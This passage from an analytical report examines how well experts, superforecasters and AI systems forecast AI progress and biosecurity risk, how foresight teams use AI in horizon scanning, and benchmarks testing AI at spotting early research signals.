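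A hazard scan is meant to find that 2 per cent event, so its organisers shouldn't worry much about this baseline. The trend rule is a more serious alternative where there is a long data series, because it is free and requires no expertise. Neither rule helps to choose the questions, though, which the tournament's organisers had done before anyone made a forecast.

### A threshold crossed years early

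For its second study, the institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary of the results, 78 per cent of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 per cent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated when AI would gain each of 13 possible capabilities. For most, they thought some time between 2030 and 2040 was likely.

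One of the 13 thresholds was for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to run the test on current models, and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the virologists' level by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also crossed a second threshold, which concerned long written answers to questions about biological risk.

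The typical participant's forecast was therefore at least five years too late for an event that was only months away. An official who relied on the survey would have planned on five more years to prepare than there were. Doubts about what the test measures don't excuse the error, because participants were asked to predict the test score, and they knew the subject.

### Risk estimates that nobody can check yet

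The same participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI had matched the virologists by early 2026. The estimate was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their models' safety rules and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

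These numbers are opinions. The institute could check the forecast about the virology test against the scores, but no event has tested the estimates of risk or the belief that safeguards would remove most of it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that a computer security panel can consult decades of recorded incidents, while biosecurity specialists have to reason about attacks that have not occurred. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that different groups of experts disagree, so even the human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging any other method.

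These estimates are also hard to interpret because they are conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The answer could be yes because a bad economy helped them to win. Similarly, an expert who imagined AI passing the virology test by early 2026 was imagining that AI had improved much faster than expected. The expert may have raised their risk estimate because of everything else such AI could do, and the ability to pass the test may itself add little danger.

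The condition has since been met, so if the forecast is taken literally, the median expert should now put the risk for 2028 at 1.5 per cent. The institute surveyed another panel after o3 had reached the threshold, and its median was still 0.3 per cent, even though the question was broader and also covered outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The two panels may have contained people with different views, or the test result may have alarmed specialists less once it had happened. In the second case, the fivefold increase was a poor guide to what specialists would later think.

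### The trial with novices

That later panel also made a forecast that it could soon check against the actual result. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, was running a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on practical tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the filters for dangerous subjects switched off.

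The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This one-person difference is not evidence that AI helped or hindered participants.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict these two rates. The table gives each group's median prediction, along with the assumptions the trial's planners used to decide how many participants they needed.

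| | Number of people | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Trial planners | – | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Actual result** | | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off. Specialists may forget how hard their routine tasks are for a beginner. But the ranking is uncertain because the groups were so small. The clearest difference was between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the group with AI. It had a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance, and the evidence for the other differences was much weaker. Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers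 to test how much the order depended on luck, and it stayed the same in more than 75 per cent of cases.

The planners had consulted experts and run pilots, but their assumptions were less accurate than the median forecast. Hong and colleagues say the work was considerably harder for novices than those preparations had suggested, although one task was easier than expected. Dropouts explain little of the error. The trial counted people who missed too many sessions as failures, but 64 people in each group attended regularly, and even if all the successes came from them, the success rates would be only 6 per cent with AI and 8 per cent without.

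The 27 per cent forecast for the AI group failed more clearly than the 12 per cent forecast for the internet-only group. If the true success rate with AI had been 27 per cent, about 21 of the 77 people should have succeeded, and a result of four or fewer would occur about once in a million trials. The internet-only forecast could still have been roughly right, since a true rate of 12 per cent would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9 per cent of the time.

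The trial is also less conclusive about the effect of AI than about the success rates. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success by 2.25 (27 ÷ 12). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* uses a statistical model that draws on all the tasks and gives a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.4 for that multiple, so the forecast is near the top of the range. The model's central estimate is about 1.3, close to the multiple implied by the virologists' medians (40 ÷ 30). The virologists predicted the success rates least accurately but may have predicted the effect of AI best, though a ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individuals believed.

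A larger trial might well have found an effect. So few people in either group finished that this one had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the trial team, suggests that such trials may understate what AI can do in the real world, since many participants are slow to learn how to use it. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and much stronger ones have followed, so the result applies to the AI of mid-2025.

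### Better scores, less help than expected

In these studies, forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on written tests and overestimated how well people would do with its help. The first error may have led to the second. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, AI had outscored 94 per cent of virologists on written questions in their own specialties, according to METR, so it was natural to assume that much of this knowledge would pass to the user.

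One reason it might not, according to Hong and colleagues, is that experts can tell when an answer is wrong and know what to ask next, whereas novices often can't do either. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them. People without it became more convinced that it would have helped, which was much the same mistake the forecasters made.

Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked newer forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of his fellow panellists predicted less, but AI reached 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000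 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems and seemed to have solved one of the famous Millennium Prize problems. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had given AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem within the year.

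The evidence that forecasters overestimate practical effects is much thinner, because here it comes from one trial. Hong and colleagues point to research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of social science experiments in general, so the error may have little to do with AI. Forecasters underestimated two other practical measures. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

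Revenue and use show that people find AI worth paying for, and a company can profit from many small improvements to work its customers already know how to do. The trial tested whether AI could take beginners through a long practical job from start to finish, which is harder. A panel assessing a new hazard has to decide whether the hazard is more like improving familiar work or guiding a beginner through a whole job, and it can't decide that from test scores.

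### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on near-term questions to judge whose long-term forecasts deserved most weight. They divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

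There may be a relationship that this test was too weak to find. Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and if nearly all the participants were about equally good, their small differences in accuracy could predict little. Forecasting long-run risk may also require different knowledge. Someone who is excellent at estimating next year's price of hydrogen can have no special insight into whether AI will be dangerous in 2080.

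Experts gave the four AI results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did, which is a reason to trust them more about the speed of AI progress. Specialists were also more worried about AI in the long run, but the four results are weaker evidence for that worry. A catastrophe also depends on how people use AI, whether safeguards work and how governments respond, and the results tested none of this. Someone could just as selectively cite the trial to argue that better forecasters worry less, since the 15 people who forecast its results most accurately put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18 per cent, below the whole panel's 0.3 per cent.

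That gap is small compared with the disagreement within the panel. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or higher, so even the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. The median of 0.3 per cent does not show this spread, which is wide enough for an official to use the panel to justify almost any level of spending on prevention.

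Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having learned the trial's result. Parry and colleagues report that 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A small change seems right, since this was one small trial of models already being replaced. The answers also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that the new information built consensus, but the forecasters had also seen each other's estimates, and Dalkey found decades ago that answers converge under those conditions whether or not the group is right.

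The panel's new forecasts will be easier to judge. The median forecaster expects 7 per cent of participants with AI to succeed if Active Site repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent if it does so in 2030. Both figures are close to the 2025 result, so the panel expects very little improvement in five years. The forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory and may now expect too little, as they did with its test scores.

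*Improving judgments of existential risk*, a proposal for a new generation of tournaments, accepts that long-run debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh competing claims. It recommends scoring short-term forecasts strictly and experimenting with new methods for long-term ones. The 2022 tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. The participants will have an eight-year record in 2030, which is still short for judging estimates of risk that run to 2100.

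## How foresight teams use AI today and what they report

Many people who run horizon scans now use AI in their work. They have published a fair amount about which tasks they give it and how much time it saves, but very little about whether it makes their scans more accurate. Saving time has some value, but a team that finishes sooner can still miss the same hazards.

### What practitioners say

The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a white paper produced with the OECD, gives the broadest picture. In mid-2025 the two organisations surveyed 167 foresight experts from government, business, universities and civil society in 55 countries. Two-thirds of them used AI for foresight. Of those users, 69 per cent used it to analyse or group trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent for horizon scanning (about 40 per cent of all respondents).

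These shares may be too high for the profession as a whole. The organisers found respondents through their own networks and the Dubai Future Foundation's, and people active in an international network of futurists are probably keener on new tools than officials who do a little scanning alongside other duties. But the figures are more than a year old, and use has probably grown since.

Most of the use was basic. Of the respondents, 51 per cent relied on off-the-shelf tools, 12 per cent used customised ones and 32 per cent combined the two. The majority used AI only in the research phase, to gather and summarise material. The Forum estimates that this speeds up work by about 10 to 15 per cent, or two to three days in a month of work. A smaller group used AI to criticise their ideas and suggest scenarios, and very few had built it into the whole process.

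The 10 to 15 per cent figure is an impression, since nobody timed the work. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them by 19 per cent.

Some claims are much larger. Queensland University of Technology's web page *Outsmarting uncertainty* advertises a 60 per cent cut in costs. The university's researchers studied a pilot that built language models into an Australian state government's foresight process, which may partly explain why the claim is larger than those from people who only ask a chatbot for summaries. According to The Living Library's *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight*, the researchers saw potential for better scenarios and faster data processing but found that people still had to validate the results. A 60 per cent saving would let a small team scan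 more often, which might be worthwhile even if each scan were no better.

Survey respondents who used AI cited saving time in 39 per cent of the benefits they reported, and better quality or scope in 7 per cent. These figures come from grouping respondents' comments, so they reflect which benefits came to mind, not how many people would agree with each if asked directly.

Among users, 43 per cent called AI highly useful or essential, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not used it for foresight. The Forum concludes that experience makes people see AI as more useful. Experience may have that effect, but people who find a tool useless tend to stop using it, which would produce the same gap.

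### What worries them

The most common complaint, at 30 per cent, was that AI produces unreliable, shallow or unoriginal work. Others were that it does not show its sources or reasoning (12 per cent) and that it relies on English-language, Western and historical material (10 per cent). Respondents also mentioned hallucinations, meaning facts or sources that a model made up.

Invented content is a particular problem for horizon scanning because a real weak signal may appear in only one or two obscure documents, so a scanner can't dismiss a surprising claim just because nobody else has reported it. Someone has to check the original document, and the Forum notes that this can turn the exercise into an audit. Cristofaro et al. (2026) cite an earlier warning about "hallucinated foresight", plausible stories about the future that come from biases in a model's training data rather than real signals.

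Some respondents thought AI was bound to struggle with unlikely developments because it draws on existing knowledge. The survey can't show whether they are right, and human panels also tend to favour familiar subjects.

The Forum also warns that practitioners may lose skills if they rely too much on AI. Cristofaro et al. report that people using generative AI often think less hard than people using a search engine. The survey did not measure skills. Among respondents with experience of AI, 18 per cent expected it to reduce the role of foresight practitioners within five years, while many more expected it to support them.

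Governments may find these problems harder to deal with than companies do. In the public sector, 53 per cent of respondents said they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 93 per cent in the private sector, although private-sector staff may simply be more confident. Confidentiality rules also stop officials from giving internal documents to many AI tools. Of all respondents who used AI, 27 per cent said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

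### Collecting and filtering

AI is most established at the start of a scan, where there is far more text than people can read. In 2018 the scanning team at what is now the UK Health Security Agency spent half of each day searching nearly 100 online sources for rumours of disease. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency has since used language models to scan GDELT, a database of news in more than 100 languages. The models remove duplicate reports and summarise each report by disease or symptom, place and time.

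No small team could read that many languages, so the system can plausibly catch reports that people would miss. But it still depends on somebody publishing them. Miles and colleagues point out that the earliest reports of COVID-19 came from individual doctors in Wuhan while the authorities were not acknowledging the problem.

Britain's national scanning centre for health technology, the NIHR Innovation Observatory, has made AI a central goal since it opened in 2017. *Building Automation and AI into Horizon Scanning at the NIHR Innovation Observatory* (O'Keefe, 2026), a talk for other health-technology researchers, described a database that collects clinical trial records from registries around the world, removes duplicates and sorts them into standard fields. One of the centre's tools scores trial records for relevance and keeps re-ranking them. Another uses a language model to accept or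 reject trial records and published papers automatically, although staff can override its decisions. AI summaries and automatic data extraction were still in development.

Automatic rejection is riskier than automatic collection. A person reading the accepted records will notice an irrelevant one, but nobody will notice a relevant one the software rejected unless someone also checks the rejects. O'Keefe describes what the tools do but doesn't give their error rates. Staff concerns about AI included its quality and transparency and their own lack of skills. AI has evidently not replaced the centre's staff, which has grown from nine people to nearly 70. O'Keefe attributes this growth to rising demand for scans.

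*Comparing Large Language Models For Horizon Scanning* (O’Keefe and Marshall, 2025), from the same centre, compares 25 models on 32 features, such as price, vendor support and whether an organisation can run the model on its own computers, but it doesn't show which model is best at scanning. ChatGPT helped to draft the list of features, and a chain of three chatbots then assessed the models under human supervision. Only six of the 32 features varied between models. Nineteen models could run on an organisation's own computers, which matters to a unit with confidential data, and seven were open source.

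O'Keefe and Marshall also report that five models "excelled" at handling noisy data, the feature closest to actual scanning. But they assessed the models' features and did not give all 25 a common set of messy documents and count the mistakes. A unit could use the comparison to rule out models it can't afford or install, but it would have to try the rest to choose among them.

### Finding topics by counting papers

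Text mining, in which software counts and groups terms across large collections of documents, can find topics that nobody has proposed. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published its first list of weak signals found this way in 2019, with 256 entries. *Technologies at a very early stage of development* (Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues, 2021) listed 75 for 2020, and the Joint Research Centre listed 93 for 2021. The latest list, in *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025), has 221.

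One of their main measures is "activeness", the share of a topic's papers and patents since 1996 that appeared in 2021–2023. A topic with 200 documents, 150 of them from those three years, scores 75 per cent. If researchers had published at a steady rate, the score would be about 11 per cent (3 ÷ 28). The measure can pick out an old subject in which publication has suddenly surged. "Reconfigurable intelligent surfaces", which steer radio signals, scored 95 per cent although researchers had been working on them for more than two decades.

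A topic that scores well has already attracted many researchers, so it may no longer be a weak signal. The 2024 list includes large language models, mRNA vaccines, green hydrogen and deepfake detection. Its data end in mid-2023, several months after ChatGPT made language models famous and more than two years after the first mass vaccinations with mRNA. An official would have learned more from the obscure entries, such as argyrodite electrolytes, a material for solid-state batteries. The list also has fewer distinct topics than its 221 entries, because sustainable aviation fuel appears under both aerospace and energy, and several other entries overlap.

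Eulaerts and colleagues used a version of GPT-4, a language model, to draft a short account of what each technology is and why it is new, based on the abstracts of the ten most-cited papers. Writing 221 summaries by hand would take weeks, and a reader can check a summary against ten abstracts fairly easily. But scientists have good reason to stress novelty in their abstracts, and a model prompted to explain why something is new will usually produce an explanation. For example, the entry on the 15-minute city, where residents can reach most services on foot or by bicycle, describes walkable cities as an old idea but still includes praise for the concept's "refreshing chrono-centric vision".

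One great advantage of the series over most expert scans is that anyone with the same databases can repeat the counts. The 2019 list is now seven years old, long enough to check how many of its 256 signals kept growing and how many faded.

### Replacing the expert survey

The World Economic Forum's annual list of ten emerging technologies is the most prominent scan in which AI proposes the issues. In earlier years the Forum surveyed experts for nominations. For its *Top 10 Emerging Technologies of 2026* (2026), it replaced the survey with a system built by Frontiers, a publisher of scientific journals. Three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5) used Frontiers' articles and industry news to nominate technologies in eight academic fields and 13 industries. People then did much of the selection.

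| Stage | Who or what made the choice | Technologies left |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Three language models | More than 1,200 |
| First cut | Trend scores and the Forum's own specialists | About 80 |
| Consultation | Outside researchers, over two months | 20 |
| Final vote | Advisory Council, in two 90-minute meetings | 10 |

The first number, more than 1,200, is hard to reconstruct. With up to ten nominations for each field or industry, each model could produce at most 210, and all three together 630. The Forum presumably ran the process more than once, but it does not say so.

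Staff removed more than 90% of the nominations in the first cut, before any outside researcher saw the list. They relied partly on a "trendiness" score, which reflects how often a technology's key concepts appeared in academic articles over ten years. They also removed technologies that had featured in earlier reports. The models' instructions had already excluded theoretical proposals by requiring every nomination to be realistic and applicable.

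These rules suit a list of technologies that are close to wide use, but they would work poorly for finding hazards. A danger described in only a few papers would get a low trend score, and a theoretical one would never be nominated. The later stages also favoured established technologies. Before the vote, the organisers scored each of the 20 finalists on business traction, with funding weighted at 45 per cent.

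The human checks were otherwise fairly thorough. Outside researchers judged whether each technology in their field was new and important, and recommended removing the weak ones. The council members then used a variant of the Delphi method: they assessed the candidates anonymously, met to discuss them, and voted. Two 90-minute meetings allow nine minutes for each of 20 technologies, about the same as at the bioengineering workshop in Cambridge.

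Checks of this kind improve precision more than recall. An expert who reads a list of 80 technologies can easily cross out a bad one but is less likely to notice that something is missing, especially if they see only the part that covers their own field. Council members could add "wildcard" nominations to fill gaps. The Forum does not report how many of the final ten began as wildcards, which would help show what the models had overlooked.

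The Forum also reports no comparison between the new method and the old one. If it had run the expert survey for one more year alongside the models, readers could have seen which technologies only the experts named, which only the models named, and how many of each reached the final list. The new method may be better, since three models can cover 21 fields and industries more evenly than whichever experts answer a survey. The 2026 list came out in June, so it is too early to judge the new method by how the listed technologies turn out.

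The Forum cross-checked nominations between three models, but agreement among them is weak evidence because two come from the same company and all three were trained on much of the same public text. The biosecurity panels had a similar problem because they overlapped.

### Asking chatbots for risks

While working on their review, Miles and colleagues tried Microsoft's Copilot on some questions a scanner might ask. When they asked it for types of weak signal that could warn of an outbreak, it listed sources such as school absences, drug sales and internet searches. These are sensible, but public health agencies already know about them. Copilot gave practically the same answer when they asked about signals that a disease might spread beyond the first outbreak.

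Miles and colleagues also asked Copilot whether reports of bird flu causing conjunctivitis in cattle were a weak signal for human health. Copilot treated the reports as a weak signal and suggested possible risks and precautions. The question seems to have misstated the news, because the widely reported conjunctivitis case of spring 2024 was in a Texas farm worker who had been in contact with infected cattle. They do not mention any correction from Copilot. A chatbot given a mistaken report may confidently analyze it as if it were true.

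In another trial, the project's researchers asked Copilot how a panel of experts would vote on the likely cause of future pandemics, and compared its answer with the votes of a real panel in Brazil. The experts overwhelmingly chose viruses, while Copilot gave bacteria many more votes than they did. Nobody knows yet which answer is better. Miles and colleagues suggest using such differences to start a discussion and counter groupthink. This seems reasonable as long as nobody mistakes the simulated votes for data about experts. These trials date from 2023 and 2024, and current models might do much better.

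Marchi and Corbetta (2026) used stronger models in a more recent study, *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to list and rank ten risks of using AI in interventional pulmonology, in which doctors examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as bronchoscopes. Claude then sorted the 50 answers into eight broad groups, and two people checked its work. In every model's ranking, the top two risks were errors by the AI or doctors trusting it too much.

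Five of the eight groups appeared on all five models' lists, and the other three on four of the five. By Marchi and Corbetta's own counts, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each covered all eight groups, while Claude missed two and DeepSeek missed one. They nevertheless conclude that no single model covered all eight, and recommend asking several. Doing so may still be a good precaution.

The models differed more from doctors than from each other. In an earlier survey by Marchi and Corbetta, 118 specialists ranked deskilling, the loss of skill through reliance on AI, as their top research priority. All five models listed it, but none ranked it above third. The doctors may know something from experience that published text does not convey. Some evidence from another field supports their concern. After a period of working with AI, doctors performing colonoscopies found fewer growths when they worked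 without it.

Marchi and Corbetta acknowledge that the two rankings are not directly comparable. The doctors rated prepared statements about research, whereas the models had to generate risks and rank them against each other. A risk can deserve research because little is known about it, even if other risks do more harm. The study shows that current models can quickly produce a list of the main known concerns in a narrow field, although liability, patients' consent and the cost of equipment did not emerge as separate groups. It can't show whether the models would have listed any of these risks before specialists had written about them.

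### The same exercise with and without AI

No published study appears to compare the same horizon scan done with and without AI. Eulaerts and colleagues cite two studies, from 2018 and 2020, that compared text mining with expert review, one on solar power and one on renewable energy. Both were done before language models were in common use.

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a brainstorming experiment about AI products. The products included an educational soft toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative and an app for arranging assisted dying. Participants used the Futures Wheel, a method in which people list the consequences of a development, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on for three rounds. The researchers recruited 84 people online, half experts and half laypeople, and each worked alone.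 Forty-eight had no help, and the other 36 could consult a chatbot or press a button to generate consequences.

Experts without AI came up with 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, while a smaller group of experts with AI came up with 23 to 32. AI made little difference to laypeople, who came up with 14 to 20 without it and 13 to 23 with it. Some of the experts' additional risks may have come directly from the button. The share of risks that raters considered systemic, meaning that the harm could spread widely through society, varied too much between products to show a clear gain from AI.

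The researchers also ran a fully automated version, in which six copies of GPT-4.1 mini played characters with attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. Raters judged 93 per cent of its risks to be systemic, a far higher share than for most of the human lists. This was partly because the researchers had given the models a definition of a systemic consequence and told them to look for one. Raters thought the risks people had listed were more likely to happen and more severe, but less novel, though even the automated risks averaged no more than 3 out of 5 for novelty. Different groups of experts rated the two sets, so small differences in these scores mean little.

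The experiment tests only part of a scan. The researchers had already chosen the products, so nobody had to find an overlooked development. They measured quality by opinion because there were no outcomes to check. Within those limits, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that AI can lengthen an expert's list.

Seven senior specialists then reviewed the automated lists for the three less mature products. One said there were risks they had never thought about in that way, and several found it easier to start from a list than from a blank page. The specialists rejected some entries as too general, such as data breaches, which could affect almost any AI product. They also added 19 risks that the models had missed. One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would ever find out.

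## Tests of AI models: finding early signals and answering forecasting questions

Some tests compare AI models' answers with what happened, which the experiment with griefbots and soft toys did not do. They cover two separate abilities: noticing which developments will later matter, and forecasting, which starts once someone has written a precise question. AI models have had their most impressive results in forecasting, but horizon scanning depends mainly on noticing.

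### Rebuilding early signals from old papers

A direct test of whether AI can notice early signals would take years, because the testers would have to wait to see which signals grew. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the wait with a backtest, in which a system predicts past events using only what people knew before them. It took 25 topics in AI research that were well established by 2024, such as large language models and machine unlearning (removing the influence of particular data from a trained model), and asked AI systems to name the smaller research directions within each topic that had been obscure at first and had grown between 2019 and 2023. The systems were supposed to use nothing published after the end of 2023.

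The 25 topics that Zhou and colleagues treat as mature come from the Joint Research Centre's 2024 list of weak signals.

To build the answer key, they collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. A language model read the abstracts of the papers published up to 2023 and extracted up to two research directions from each. Some were problems, such as privacy leakage, and others were methods, such as letting a language model look things up before it answers. Software merged the near-duplicates. For each of the 133,426 candidates, Zhou and colleagues calculated what share of the topic's papers dealt with it in each year, and they kept those that passed four tests:

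- The share followed a rising curve.
- It was low before the rise began.
- The growth lasted until 2023.
- The share in 2024 was at least 1.2 times its earlier peak.

Only 125 candidates passed. Two of the researchers then inspected each one and kept 66: 34 problems and 32 methods. They rejected nearly all the others because the growth was too irregular, for example with one paper in 2019, another in 2023 and none in between.

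Retrieval augmentation, in which a model looks things up before answering, shows the pattern Zhou and colleagues wanted. With its share of the language-model literature in 2023 set to 1, the share rose from 0.03 in 2019 to 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021 and 0.45 in 2022, and reached 2.95 in 2024. Part of the 2024 jump may come from a change in the counting. Through 2023, they counted papers whose abstracts dealt with the research direction, but for 2024 they counted papers that cited any of the early papers. They made the change because research directions often get new names as they mature. However, scientists also cite a lot of work in passing, so the 2024 count may include papers that don't deal with the direction.

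### What the systems found and missed

Zhou and colleagues tested seven systems. Three answered from memory, two received 50 relevant papers for each topic, and two were research agents that searched for papers themselves. Each had to give at least ten guesses, with the most confident first. A different model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which guesses matched the answer key. Two people repeated the marking and reached similar scores.

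| System | How it worked | F1 | Signals covered by first ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Memory | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50 papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Own searches | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Memory | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | Own searches | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Memory | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |

Even the best system missed more than four-fifths of the signals with its first ten guesses. The systems' ranking means little, because a handful of extra matches would change it. The Tongyi agent covered 6.6 per cent of the signals without searching and 18.2 per cent with up to eight rounds of searching, but only 10.4 per cent with no limit on searching.

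GPT-5.4's wrong guesses were often about a neighbouring subject. For trustworthy AI, the answer key listed problems with people's trust, such as whether users rely on AI to the right degree, while GPT-5.4 listed technical weaknesses of the models. In other cases it chose the wrong level of detail, naming small components of image-recognition systems where the key had whole families of designs. Some guesses used the right vocabulary for the wrong idea. For masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, all 14 guesses were about ways of training such models, but the key had offshoots such as applying the same method to video.

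In other cases it found only some of the problems on the answer key. For machine unlearning, it found one of the two problems with its ninth guess and missed the other. For large language models, it found two of the five with its tenth and eleventh guesses. A team that read only the first five guesses for each topic would have seen none of these matches.

### How much the low scores mean

The F1 scores look worse than they are, partly because the lists of signals are so short. Zhou and colleagues scored each topic's problems and methods separately, which divides the 66 signals into 30 lists, 16 of which contain a single signal. A system that makes ten guesses for one of those 16 lists and finds the signal has a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.10 × 1 ÷ 1.10 = 0.18. Even a system that found every signal on all 30 lists, with ten guesses per list and one match per signal,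 would have an average F1 of about 33 per cent. The best score, 10.1 per cent, is about 30 per cent of that practical maximum. Coverage does not have this problem, and at 18.5 per cent it is still low.

The matching was also strict. A guess counted only if it named the same specific research topic as the key, though the wording could differ. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 of the 589 guesses that matched nothing and asked two people, who could not see the key, whether each was a defensible early signal. One accepted 57 and the other 49, so about half the apparent false alarms may have been reasonable suggestions. But "defensible" is an easier standard than the four tests on publication counts, and people judging in 2026 know which ideas became popular.

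The answer key can be too strict. In the literature on an older type of image-recognition network, contrastive pretraining, a way of training models on unlabelled data, went from one paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023. It fell to seven in 2024 because researchers had moved on to using it with a newer type of network. Under the test's rules it was not an early signal, although a scanner who named it in 2020 would have identified a technique that went on to succeed elsewhere.

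Seven of the 25 topics had no signal that survived the checks. Zhou and colleagues say a good system should have named no signals for these topics, yet every system offered some, about six per list on average. This would be a serious fault in a hazard scanner, which must be able to report that it has found nothing. But the instructions asked for at least ten guesses, so an empty answer would have violated them.

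Leakage, where a system learns the outcome it is supposed to predict, works in the opposite direction. The researchers point out that it would raise the scores, so the models' true ability may be even lower. They could block later papers from the searches, but they could only ask the models to ignore what they had learned in training, which for some extended well past 2023. Leakage doesn't seem to have helped much, since Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, had more opportunity to learn what happened than the DeepSeek model from May 2025 but scored about half as well.

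Most importantly, Zhou and colleagues did not give the task to human experts for comparison. They also left out older text-mining methods, because those produce general trends and not lists of signals for a chosen topic. Ten per cent may be a poor score, or it may be better than most AI researchers would have managed at the end of 2023. The result shows that the systems tested are unreliable at this task, but not whether people would do better.

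The task also differs from scanning for hazards. The systems were told in advance which topics would mature, whereas a real scanner has to work that out. The subject was AI research, where papers are plentiful and growth in their number is a fair sign of a topic's success. A hazard may appear in very few papers and can do great harm without ever becoming a popular research subject.

### Predicting the next papers

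*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on seven related tasks, using 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 and keeping the second year for testing. In the task closest to noticing early signals, a system received the earlier papers that had most influenced a new one and had to write the new paper's title and abstract. A language model then scored how similar the content was to the real title and abstract, from 1 to 10. A paraphrase of the real abstract scored 10.

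The best system, a version of GPT-5 that could search the older literature, averaged 5.86, compared with 4.31 for returning one of the supplied papers at random. Some individual predictions were very good. Given six papers on topics such as unanswerable questions and how models represent truth, the system predicted a study that would find a direction in a model's internal activity that marks questions the model cannot answer. The real paper did almost exactly that, and the prediction scored 9.

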